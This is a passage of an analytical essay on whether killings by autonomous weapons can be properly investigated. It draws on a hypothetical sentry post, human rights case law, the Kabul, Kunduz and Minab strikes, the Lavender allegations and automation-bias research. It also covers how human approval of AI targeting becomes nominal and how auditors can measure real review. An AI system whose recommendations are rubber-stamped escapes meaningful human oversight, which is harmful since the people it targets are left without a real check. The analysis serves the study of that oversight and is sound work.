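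Software that uses randomness is harder to test because a rare error may not appear even in 100 runs. If the software fires on the man's data in 3 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no shot in 100 independent runs is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. Investigators who saw no shot might wrongly conclude that the shot was impossible and that somebody had tampered with the post. A post that monitors the fence every night has many chances to make a rare error.

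A more basic limit is that rerunning the post's software can't show how the man would have responded if it had acted differently. Suppose investigators want to know whether a second warning would have saved him. They can change the settings so that the software plays another warning before it fires, and feed it the stored video. But the man in the video will carry on exactly as he did that night, because he never heard the second warning. Once the changed software does something the original did not, the rest of the video no longer shows what would have happened.

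Whether a killing was absolutely necessary depends on questions such as whether a floodlight would have worked. A complete log can show that the post never tried one, but investigators still have to judge how people would have reacted to it.

### What police body cameras changed

An investigation needs more than good evidence to be effective under the criteria in *Jordan*. Police body cameras are a useful test of how much recording alone can achieve, because police forces introduced them partly to make officers more accountable.

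A 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, suggested that police body cameras had a calming effect (Inlander, *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*). The largest test, in Washington DC, covered 2,224 officers and randomly assigned cameras to some of them (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*). The researchers used administrative data to follow both groups for at least seven months. They found that the cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, civilian complaints, other police activity and judicial outcomes.

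The trial may have missed some effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect on Police* notes that officers without cameras may have changed their behaviour because colleagues nearby were wearing them. If so, the two groups would look alike even though the cameras worked. The data also left out unreported uses of force.

Later findings are more mixed. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed thirty studies in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (2020) and found no consistent effect on the use of force. They found signs that cameras might reduce it where officers had little discretion over when to record. In New York, where randomly chosen precincts received cameras, residents of those precincts did not rate the police significantly better or worse than residents elsewhere.

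These studies mostly measure whether people behave differently when a camera is running. That question doesn't apply to the software in a sentry post, which will not become more careful because somebody may watch the video. The prospect of review could still influence the engineer who sets the threshold, but the results from Washington are a reason to doubt that it would have much effect.

Evidence from Chicago bears more directly on whether recordings help investigators. In *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (2021), Çubukçu and colleagues found that after the city introduced cameras, investigators closed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and more complaints ended in discipline. Cameras may therefore help to prove misconduct even if they do little to prevent it, provided that somebody has the job of examining complaints and the power to act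 on them.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. People controlled the drone remotely and chose the target, but the strike left the kind of record that supporters of autonomous weapons promise. The military had followed the car by drone for about eight hours and had video of the strike.

The US strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Zemari Ahmadi, the driver of the targeted car, worked for an American aid organisation. At first, the military announced that it had removed an imminent threat from the Islamic State's Afghan branch. It said large secondary explosions indicated explosives in the car, and that it had no indication of civilian deaths. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous" three days after it took place.

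Journalists did most to correct this account. *The New York Times* published its investigation on 10 September, after reporters visited the house and interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues. They also obtained security camera footage from his employer's office, which showed him loading containers of water into the car. They found no sign of a second explosion. A week later the military admitted that the strike was a mistake.

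An Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the case. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. He reported that the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though a viewer could easily have missed it at the time. Nobody was disciplined. The public saw the drone footage only in January 2022, after *The New York Times* sued for it.

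Arkin describes a similar bias, which he calls "scenario fulfillment", as a human weakness that robots need not share. He may be right about the moment of firing. In Kabul, however, the bias also affected how officials understood their own video, and it could affect how they review footage from a sentry post. If they believe the post shoots only armed intruders, they may see a rifle in a grainy picture of a branch. The correction in Kabul depended on a private camera and on people who had known the dead man, sources the military did not control. In the sentry case, the sister could explain why her brother was at the fence and say whether he had ever owned a gun, but someone would have to ask her.

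### Two files on the same death

Suppose that on the same night a guard with a rifle but no camera had stood where the post is, and had shot the same man for the same mistaken reason. The post meets the full specification, and there is a file on each death.

| Question | The guard's file | The post's file |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A statement taken at eleven in the morning, after he had talked to his sergeant; an autopsy; three cartridge cases | Video, sound and a log of one warning, four seconds before the first of three shots |
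| Why? | He says he took the branch for a rifle | A score of 0.71, a threshold of 0.70, and the exact image that the software classified |
| Was it justified? | He says the man raised the branch and ignored two warnings | Video of the man walking with the branch at his side; no alternatives to firing in the log |
| Who answers for it? | The guard, and perhaps whoever trained and instructed him | The names of the engineer who lowered the threshold, the official who approved the post and the guard who was off duty |

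The post's file is clearly the better record of what happened. The autopsy can show where the bullets entered the man's body, but not how many warnings he heard.

The software's file also better explains why the shot was fired, though its advantage here is smaller. The guard can give his reason in words, but if investigators ask why a branch looked like a rifle, he probably cannot tell them much more than "it just did". Investigators can rerun the software without the branch to see whether it would still have fired, which they cannot do with the guard. They can also establish that the software would not have fired at the earlier threshold of 0.90. The guard's file would be more useful if the shot had depended on a judgement about the man's intentions, because investigators could question the guard about it.

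For this death, the post's file is also better evidence of whether the killing was justified, because the video shows that the man threatened nobody. With only the guard's file, investigators might have to accept that the guard had honestly and reasonably believed he was in danger. But if the man had been carrying a real rifle on his shoulder, the video might not settle whether he was about to use it. The guard's file could then be more useful, because investigators could examine the guard's reasons for shooting, whereas the post would have only a score.

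The guard's file makes it easier to establish who is responsible for the death, at least for a prosecutor, because one person decided to shoot. The post's file names more people, but each can blame the others, and perhaps none of them committed a crime. The post's file is more useful for tracing planning mistakes, which were the worst mistakes in *McCann*, because a log of settings leads investigators directly to the people who made such choices, while an inquiry into a guard may not look beyond the guard.

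This comparison favours the post because the guard had no camera. If the state gave him a camera and microphone that he could not switch off, and sealed the recordings in the same way, his file would be about as good on what happened. It would probably be better on justification, since investigators would have both the video and his reasons. The post's file would be clearly better only at explaining errors of recognition. With the original post, which overwrites its memory every hour, the guard's file would be better on all four questions. Most of the machine's advantage comes from its recorder, which a state can install without letting a machine decide whom to shoot.

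## Requiring a person to take each lethal decision

If a guard with a sealed camera had fired the shot at the fence, investigators would have had a good recording and could also have questioned him. A state can therefore make killings easier to investigate by requiring an identifiable person to decide on each particular target, with enough information and time to judge and the power to refuse. Such a person is slower than software and has to be paid, so a government may fairly ask what investigators would learn from him that they could not learn from a full log.

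Investigators can ask a witness about things that a log's designers did not think to record. If the sister mentions that her brother limped, they can ask the guard whether he noticed and what he made of it. They can also ask why he didn't wait for the patrol. If he replies that his sergeant had told the unit to stop wasting time on warnings, they know to question the sergeant next. Because the guard could have refused to fire, he has to explain why he didn't, and a court can punish him if his explanation is bad enough. He also had a belief about this particular man when he fired, and European human rights law judges a shooting by a state agent largely on what the agent believed.

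### The honest-belief test

In *McCann*, the Court accepted that force may be justified if the person who used it honestly believed, for what seemed good reasons at the time, that it was necessary, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The judges thought that a stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on police and soldiers and might endanger their lives or other people's. Lawyers continued to argue about how good the reasons had to be.

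The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) largely settled the argument. On 22 July 2005, two police officers in the London Underground shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer. De Menezes's cousin complained that investigators could not properly decide whether the shooting was justified, because English law made them consider only whether the officers' belief was honest, not whether it was reasonable.

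The Court rejected the complaint by thirteen votes to four. It explained that judges must put themselves in the position of the person who fired and mainly decide whether he honestly and genuinely believed that force was necessary. His reasons, as things looked to him at the time, are evidence of his honesty, not a separate requirement. The judges then consider whether he used more force than the danger he perceived required.

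An officer can therefore pass the test with a belief that a detached observer would call unreasonable, though he will find it harder to persuade anyone that he really held it. In cases of alleged self-defence, the Court had found violations only when it disbelieved the shooter or thought the force wholly disproportionate, never because the reasons for an honest belief were too weak.

The de Menezes investigation also shows how much investigators can do when recordings are in doubt. There were concerns about the station's security tapes, hard drives were missing from the train, and someone may have altered the surveillance log. The Court found that none of these problems was central. The investigators had taken nearly 890 witness statements and kept more than 800 exhibits, and the family could cross-examine seventy-one witnesses at the inquest.

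### Whose belief counts when a machine fires

No person fires the shot at the fence, so a judge cannot put herself in the shooter's position. If she treated the score of 0.71 as the post's "belief" that the man was armed, every malfunction would pass the main part of the test, because software cannot be dishonest. The Court makes allowances for an officer who has to react in the heat of the moment to save his own life or someone else's. That reason for leniency would not apply to a sentry post, which has no life to lose.

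A judge could instead ignore belief and look only at the facts. The man was unarmed and threatened nobody, so shooting him was not absolutely necessary. This approach is simple, but much stricter than the rule for a guard who makes the same mistake. The state would object that this would put it in breach of the right to life whenever a machine made such a mistake, however carefully officials had tested the machine. No judgment discussed here settles the point.

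A court seems more likely to examine the people behind the post, much as the judges in *McCann* examined the planners. Each of them had beliefs that investigators could test.

| Person | What they may have believed | What investigators could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who lowered the firing threshold | Nearly everyone whom the post marks as armed will be armed | Test results at the new threshold |
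| The official who approved the post for this fence | The post can tell an attacker from someone who is merely crossing | Trials on similar ground and the manufacturer's warnings |
| The officer who switched on the automatic mode | An attack was likely and no local people would come near | Intelligence reports and records of earlier crossings |
| The supervisor who left the screen unwatched | The post would not fire without a guard's approval | Training materials and the settings log |

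None of these people believed anything about the man himself. The engineer had a belief only about how often people with a given score are armed. If tests had shown the scores to be accurate, anyone who set the threshold at 0.70 accepted that about three in ten of the people who scored just above it would be unarmed. A guard who was only seventy per cent sure could at least describe what he saw and how little time he had. The engineer chose the number at a desk, in no danger, and would find it hard to argue that shooting all of those people was absolutely necessary.

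A human decision makes a killing easier to explain, but it also gives the state a defence. If the guard says that he took the branch for a rifle, and the judges believe him, the state will probably win on the shooting itself and can lose only on how it planned and supervised his work. The sister might well have a better case against a state that had used a machine. Supporters of human control must therefore base their argument on what an investigation can find out, not on families winning more often.

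### The Kunduz air strike

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) concerned an investigation that depended on what one officer had believed. On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base near Kunduz. The insurgents enlisted villagers to siphon off the fuel. The base's commander, whom the judges call Colonel K., had aerial video of the scene, and an informant repeatedly told the base that only insurgents were there.

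To obtain American warplanes, the colonel falsely declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. He refused, chose the smallest bombs available, and gave the order. Two 500-pound bombs fell at 1.49 a.m., killing Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight, and an unknown number of other people. Germany later paid the families of 91 of the dead.

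Germany's Federal Prosecutor General opened a criminal investigation into the colonel and a sergeant who had assisted him. Under German law, the colonel was guilty of a war crime only if he had meant to cause disproportionate civilian harm. Whether the strike was lawful under the law of war also depended on what he could expect when he ordered it. The prosecutor concluded that the colonel had been convinced no civilians were present, and closed the case in April 2010.

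The evidence of that belief came first from the colonel's own account, since no camera could record what he believed. The thermal images showed people as dots of heat, and Taliban fighters dressed like everyone else, so the images were consistent with his account but did not prove it. For the informant's reports, the prosecutor relied on a captain, the only person present when they came in. The captain and the others in the command centre testified that they had also assumed only insurgents were at the river.

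The recordings let the prosecutor check these accounts. The radio traffic contained no sign that the colonel expected civilian deaths, and the video matched the informant's description. The hour and the distance to the nearest village, at least 850 metres, also made the colonel's assumption plausible. The prosecutor needed both kinds of evidence, because the recordings consisted of images of dots and some radio conversations, and the testimony was only the word of a suspect and his subordinates.

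The investigation had obvious defects. Soldiers first inspected the site on foot nearly eleven hours after the strike, when local people had already removed the bodies. Those soldiers served under the colonel, and he took part in some of the early investigative steps himself, which the European Court of Human Rights said he should not have done. The prosecutor did not question the colonel until March 2010, and closed the case without hearing the boys' father.

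The judges nevertheless found unanimously that Germany had met its duty to investigate. The cause of death and the man who gave the order had been known from the start. The colonel's state of mind mattered most. Radio recordings and thermal images supported the prosecutor's finding on that, and the authorities had secured them immediately as evidence "which could not be tampered with". The Court saw no realistic risk that the defects had contaminated the decisive evidence.

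Hanan's lawyers had argued that an honest belief was at most a defence, and that the prosecutor should also have examined whether the strike was objectively lawful and whether the colonel had been negligent. They also complained that both witnesses the prosecutor questioned were the colonel's subordinates. Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, called the finding of no violation unconvincing. The complaint about the witnesses has some force. The recordings could corroborate what the colonel saw and ordered, but the prosecutor depended heavily on him and his subordinates for evidence of what he thought.

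If an autonomous aircraft had selected the tankers by itself, the investigators would have had the same thermal images and perhaps much more data, but no colonel whose beliefs they could examine. The Court excused the failure to count the dead partly because the number had no bearing on what the colonel had believed, and it excused the failure to hear the father because he could add nothing on that subject. Both excuses would be much weaker if a machine had made the decision. The number of civilians among the dead would be evidence of how badly the software had erred, and the father might have helped to establish who was at the river. If this reading is right, a state that removes the human decision will have to investigate the rest of the event more thoroughly than Germany did.

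### The responsibility gap

A prosecutor could investigate Colonel K., but Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that autonomous weapons would often leave nobody to hold responsible. They raised human rights objections to these weapons in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) and made this argument at length in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which considers each possible defendant in turn.

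The weapon cannot be guilty, because a crime requires a guilty mind as well as an act. The person who deployed it is directly responsible only if he meant to use it to commit a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is also guilty if he knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But a machine commits no crime, and its commander may be unable to foresee what it will do or to stop it in time. Programmers and manufacturers may not have foreseen the death either.

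Suing the military or its contractors would also be difficult. In the United States, the military is immune from claims over its policy choices and combat activities, and contractors who build to the government's specifications share much of that protection. Human Rights Watch objects that a scheme paying victims without proof of fault would neither condemn nor deter anyone.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that operators could not predict or prevent harmful decisions by opaque deep learning systems. It also warns that operators might use such weapons more readily if they expected the manufacturer to take the blame. At a UN meeting in May 2025, governments including Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala raised the accountability gap, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

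The usual reply is that people still design, buy and switch on these weapons, and investigators can examine what those people did. *Mind the Gap* partly agrees, accepting that anyone who uses such a weapon with criminal intent could be guilty. It treats negligence mainly as a matter for civil courts, where penalties are lighter and there is less condemnation. But in many countries, causing a death through gross carelessness is also a crime. At a peacetime border, a prosecutor would not need the doctrine of command responsibility to charge an engineer who had lowered the threshold without running any tests. The engineer need only have foreseen that such deaths were likely, not that this man would die.

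The state can be liable even if no individual is. Human Rights Watch accepts that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state", but says its concern is personal accountability. After the de Menezes shooting, a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of a health and safety offence, although no officer stood trial for the death.

The most damaging reply to the argument from the duty to investigate comes from *Armani Da Silva* itself. The right to life does not entitle a family to a prosecution or a conviction, so an investigation that finds no crime can still satisfy the duty. A human decision does not guarantee that anyone will go to prison either. Prosecutors brought no charges over Kunduz, and a guard who honestly mistook a branch for a rifle might also escape punishment.

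The accountability gap argument is stronger as a point about evidence than as one about criminal law. Human Rights Watch points out that an operator and several programmers could each blame the others, so that nobody could prove whose instructions led to a death. That would obstruct an investigation as well as a trial. Records of who chose each setting and who gave each approval would help, but investigators could still find only that many people each made a small, defensible choice.

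### A decision on each target or on each deployment

A government could answer that a person also makes a decision when someone uses an autonomous weapon. If an officer switched on the posts at dusk, her decision covered the whole night, and investigators can question her about it.

She could answer questions about the night and the fence, including why she expected an attack, but she could not explain why the man had to die, because she never considered him. The UN Human Rights Committee expects investigators to establish the reasons for targeting particular individuals, and police may shoot someone only if shooting that person is necessary. In policing, therefore, the argument requires a person to decide on each target.

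Tight limits on a deployment reduce the difference. Suppose a guard sees three men with rifles cutting through the fence and firing at a patrol, and switches on one post for two minutes, covering only the hole they made. His belief about the deployment is then almost a belief about those three men, and he could defend it in court. But if the man with the branch wandered up to the hole in the second minute, the guard would have formed no belief about him. Human Rights Watch counts limits on area, time and type of target among the possible elements of meaningful human control. It would still ban this post, because it wants a treaty prohibiting all autonomous weapons that target people.

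In war, even a person who decides to kill may not decide about each victim separately. Colonel K. made one decision about two tankers and everyone near them. He formed no belief about an eight-year-old boy, because he thought only insurgents were there. The law of war allows attacks on groups of fighters and on military objects, so the prosecutor did not need to find that he had a separate belief about each of the dead. But the colonel was deciding about a known place with people in view, whereas an officer who sends an autonomous drone to look for tankers across fifty square kilometres over the next six hours cannot know who will be standing beside the one it finds.

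For wartime attacks, the argument depends on a person deciding about a particular attack using current information. A decision to deploy the weapon meets this condition only if the weapon operates in such a small area and for such a short time that what the officer knew is still true when it fires.

### When nobody has time to decide

Some threats arrive too fast for a person to decide on each shot. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx and C-RAM systems respond automatically to incoming munitions. For example, a missile that flies at 700 metres per second and appears on a ship's radar seven kilometres away will hit in ten seconds. If the ship's gun has to destroy it at least two kilometres out, the crew has about seven seconds to identify it and approve the shot. Several missiles may arrive together, so requiring approval for each one would probably get sailors killed.

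The duty to investigate gives little reason to require a person to approve each shot by a missile-defence system. Shooting down a missile does not normally kill anyone, because nobody is on board. But if the system mistook an airliner for a missile, many people would die, and investigators would need full records and access to the officer who had switched on the automatic mode. A state could reasonably let these systems fire without individual approval, provided that a named person activates them for a limited time and the systems record what they do.

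*Mind the Gap* warns that exceptions like this tend to grow. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that armies could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, and even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. A gun that can hit a missile can also hit a small boat, so the exception should cover only incoming munitions, and the state should record every change to the list of permitted targets. Outside the exception, the rule would still put armies at a disadvantage, because if the enemy jammed a drone's radio link, the drone could not attack a target that nobody had already approved.

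People on foot are much slower than missiles. A man with a bomb who runs at six metres per second towards a crowded crossing point takes fifteen seconds to cover ninety metres. That may be enough time for a guard who is already looking at the screen, but not for one who is away from it. The main cost of a human decision at the fence is therefore the wages of guards who watch the screens constantly. If the state has forty posts and one guard can watch four screens, it needs ten guards on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with forty-hour weeks that means 42 guards, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. The state could halve the number by giving each guard eight screens, but each guard would then have less time to look at a man before deciding whether to shoot him.

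## Checking whether human approval was a real decision

Suppose the state hires the 42 guards and rewires its posts so that no gun can fire until a guard presses a button. At ten past two, a post marks the man with the branch as armed. The guard, who has three other screens to watch, presses "approve" after four seconds without enlarging the picture. The log shows his name and the time, which makes it look as if a person decided to kill, but his approval was only nominal because he accepted the machine's recommendation without assessing it.

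When investigators ask the guard why he fired, he can tell them only that the post had marked the man as armed and that the posts are usually right, which they already knew from the log. He cannot describe the man's hands or explain why he didn't wait for the patrol, because he never considered either. Identifying him may even harm the investigation, since a prosecutor who already has a suspect has less reason to look for the engineer who lowered the firing threshold or the official who gave each guard four screens.

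The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest operator in an automated system protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, even though he had little control. She traces this pattern in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

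The guard might also escape blame, which would be no better for the sister. Under the honest-belief test, the state could rely on his belief that the man was armed, even though that belief came directly from the software. A court could avoid that result by examining the people who organised the guard's work, but it would need evidence of how guards at the fence usually handled recommendations.

Shany doubts that autonomous and partly autonomous systems are as distinct as they seem, because human control over sophisticated military software is eroding. If every guard approves everything, the main difference between the rewired post and the original is that a person can be blamed.

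### The Lavender allegations

The best-known allegations of nominal approval concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The investigation *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. +972 Magazine published it with its partner Local Call on 3 April 2024.

According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt its lists and did not require them to check why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Officers did this although they knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per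 cent of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

Checking that a target is male does not help establish whether he is a fighter. If the account is accurate, an investigator who questioned that officer about one of these deaths could learn that the dead person was a man and that Lavender had marked him.

The Israeli military disputes the account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required an individual assessment of the military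 advantage and the expected harm to civilians. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that in June 2024 the military gave a similar account of Habsora, a separate system that suggests targets, and added that an authorised officer had to approve each target.

The military and the officers contradict each other on what Lavender does. Their accounts of human review may both be partly right, because the military mostly described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the accounts at least partly consistent, and asks whether anyone properly analysed the targets after the machine's initial assessment.

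The published figures are not enough to answer that question. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own habit. The 10 per cent figure came from an internal assessment that sources described, and no outsider has audited it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, observes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. A log of how long officers spent on each target and which files they opened could largely settle the dispute about review.

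At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same work would take 925 working weeks, so an army that wanted to finish in a month would need about 230 officers doing nothing else. These figures are only illustrative, because the reporting doesn't show that officers reviewed every name or that the army attacked everyone on the list. But an army that generates targets on this scale must either employ a great many reviewers, let most of the targets wait, or accept very short reviews. In a 2021 book, the officer whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 described the approval of targets as part of a "human bottleneck" that a target-generating machine would resolve.

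The reviewers' experience also matters. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimony that former intelligence personnel gave to the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* about the period after October 2023. One said that reservists who had never served in intelligence came to work in the Targeting Directorate. His account is about the search for targets and does not mention reviews of Lavender's output.

Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, argues that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on such tools without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, also in +972 Magazine, makes the broader accusation that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". Whether or not he is right about Gaza, such an appearance could mislead later investigators. Each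 death would have its own file with a name and a time, and investigators who read the files one by one might never notice that the same officer had approved 180 of them in an hour.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the approval process, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

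The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown new walls and entrances for years. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, fed the outdated entry into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence for commanders. The software recommended the site as a target for the first day.

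The officials said that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Much of the work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and cuts had reduced Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

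The earlier article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had a different emphasis. Its sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who had failed to notice the changes or update the database, and thought software might well have caught the mistake. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without older images for comparison they would have had little reason to doubt the database entry.

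These accounts are compatible, and neither supports the claim that software chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point about the reporting as a whole. The US military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

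UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and they considered this worse than negligence. This is the most important official finding so far, but it covers verification as a whole and doesn't establish what any one reviewer did. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. No source cited here establishes how long anyone looked at the Minab file, which images they opened, or whether anyone had doubts.

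Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). Even if humans decided on every strike in the war, that would not show whether their decisions were any good. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time.

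### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, note that critics of military AI expect this bias to undermine the human control that "nominally attaches" to targeting software. Experiments on automation bias give those critics some support, though few of the experiments resemble a targeting officer's work.

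*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, is the closest study in subject. In two experiments, several hundred people controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave them random advice, and they could change their decision. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

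That is a large effect, but the task encouraged it. The participants were unsure of their memory and had no file to check, so asking for a second opinion was reasonable, and nobody had told them that this one was worthless. An intelligence officer can check, so the experiment is better evidence about a guard with four seconds and a blurred picture than about an analyst with a full file and an hour.

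For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated national security task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives its reviewers a half-day course might therefore move them from distrust to overconfidence. However, the participants came from the general public, and soldiers may behave differently.

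Some studies find no special deference to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information pointed the other way. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually careful. A guard who approved a machine's target without assessing it cannot explain the killing to an investigator, even if he would have deferred to a sergeant just as readily.

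### Can rules about human oversight work?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks lawmakers have put too much faith in human reviewers. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding it only when it is wrong. He also found that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use faulty software and letting agencies and their suppliers shift responsibility onto the reviewer.

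Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job. The public would then have a say in whether the agency goes ahead. He does not conclude that governments should remove the reviewer and let the software decide. His evidence comes mainly from civilian decisions, such as those in criminal courts, but his argument applies easily to the fence. A rule that "a guard must approve every shot" would permit the four-second approval of the shot that killed the man.

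Researchers who are more hopeful about reviewers usually recommend better training or better screens. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, and checking more does not guarantee catching every error. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts too and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

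The evidence for better screens is somewhat stronger. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira and colleagues gave eighteen participants a simulated targeting task. Some versions of the software organised the information, while others also recommended a decision. When fairly reliable software made a mistake, participants' accuracy fell more if the software had recommended a decision. The researchers advised giving people tools to inspect the raw data when designers cannot guarantee reliable recommendations.

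Another option is to make people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one design, participants made their own decision before seeing the software's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. At the fence, the screen could show the guard the video, ask him what the man was carrying, and then display the post's classification. If he had answered "a stick", the conflict with the post's answer would have stopped the shot, and investigators would have a record of the guard's own judgement. The extra step takes seconds, and the soldiers using the system would probably ask to have it removed.

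Expecting to have to explain a decision may also help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. An earlier study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998) by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. So investigating every shot may somewhat improve human reviews, but a state cannot rely on this effect.

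Green's main demand still holds. Training and design can improve human review, but how much depends on the task and the people, so a state that relies on its guards' approval should measure how well those guards review these recommendations.

### What an auditor can measure

An auditor at the fence could start by measuring how long the guard takes to respond to each recommendation. To judge those times, she needs to know how long a proper review takes, which she can find out by timing several experienced people as they do one carefully. She should then check every decision against that time, because an average can hide rushed approvals. If a guard approves 90 recommendations in five seconds each and spends 555 seconds on each of another ten, his average is one minute.

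A quick approval can still be a real decision. A guard who sees three men firing at a patrol does not need a minute to decide, and an analyst may take ten seconds to approve a target she has studied for a week. A slow approval may only mean that the guard left the window open while doing something else. Approval times are therefore most useful for finding suspicious decisions to examine. The guard who approved the shot at the man in four seconds could not have watched a fifteen-second video first.

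The log of human actions will also show which evidence a reviewer opened. Bahner and her colleagues similarly measured complacency by how much of the relevant information participants looked at before accepting an automated aid's advice. The auditor should distinguish the original video from the software's summary, because a reviewer who reads only the summary is relying on the software's own account to check its advice.

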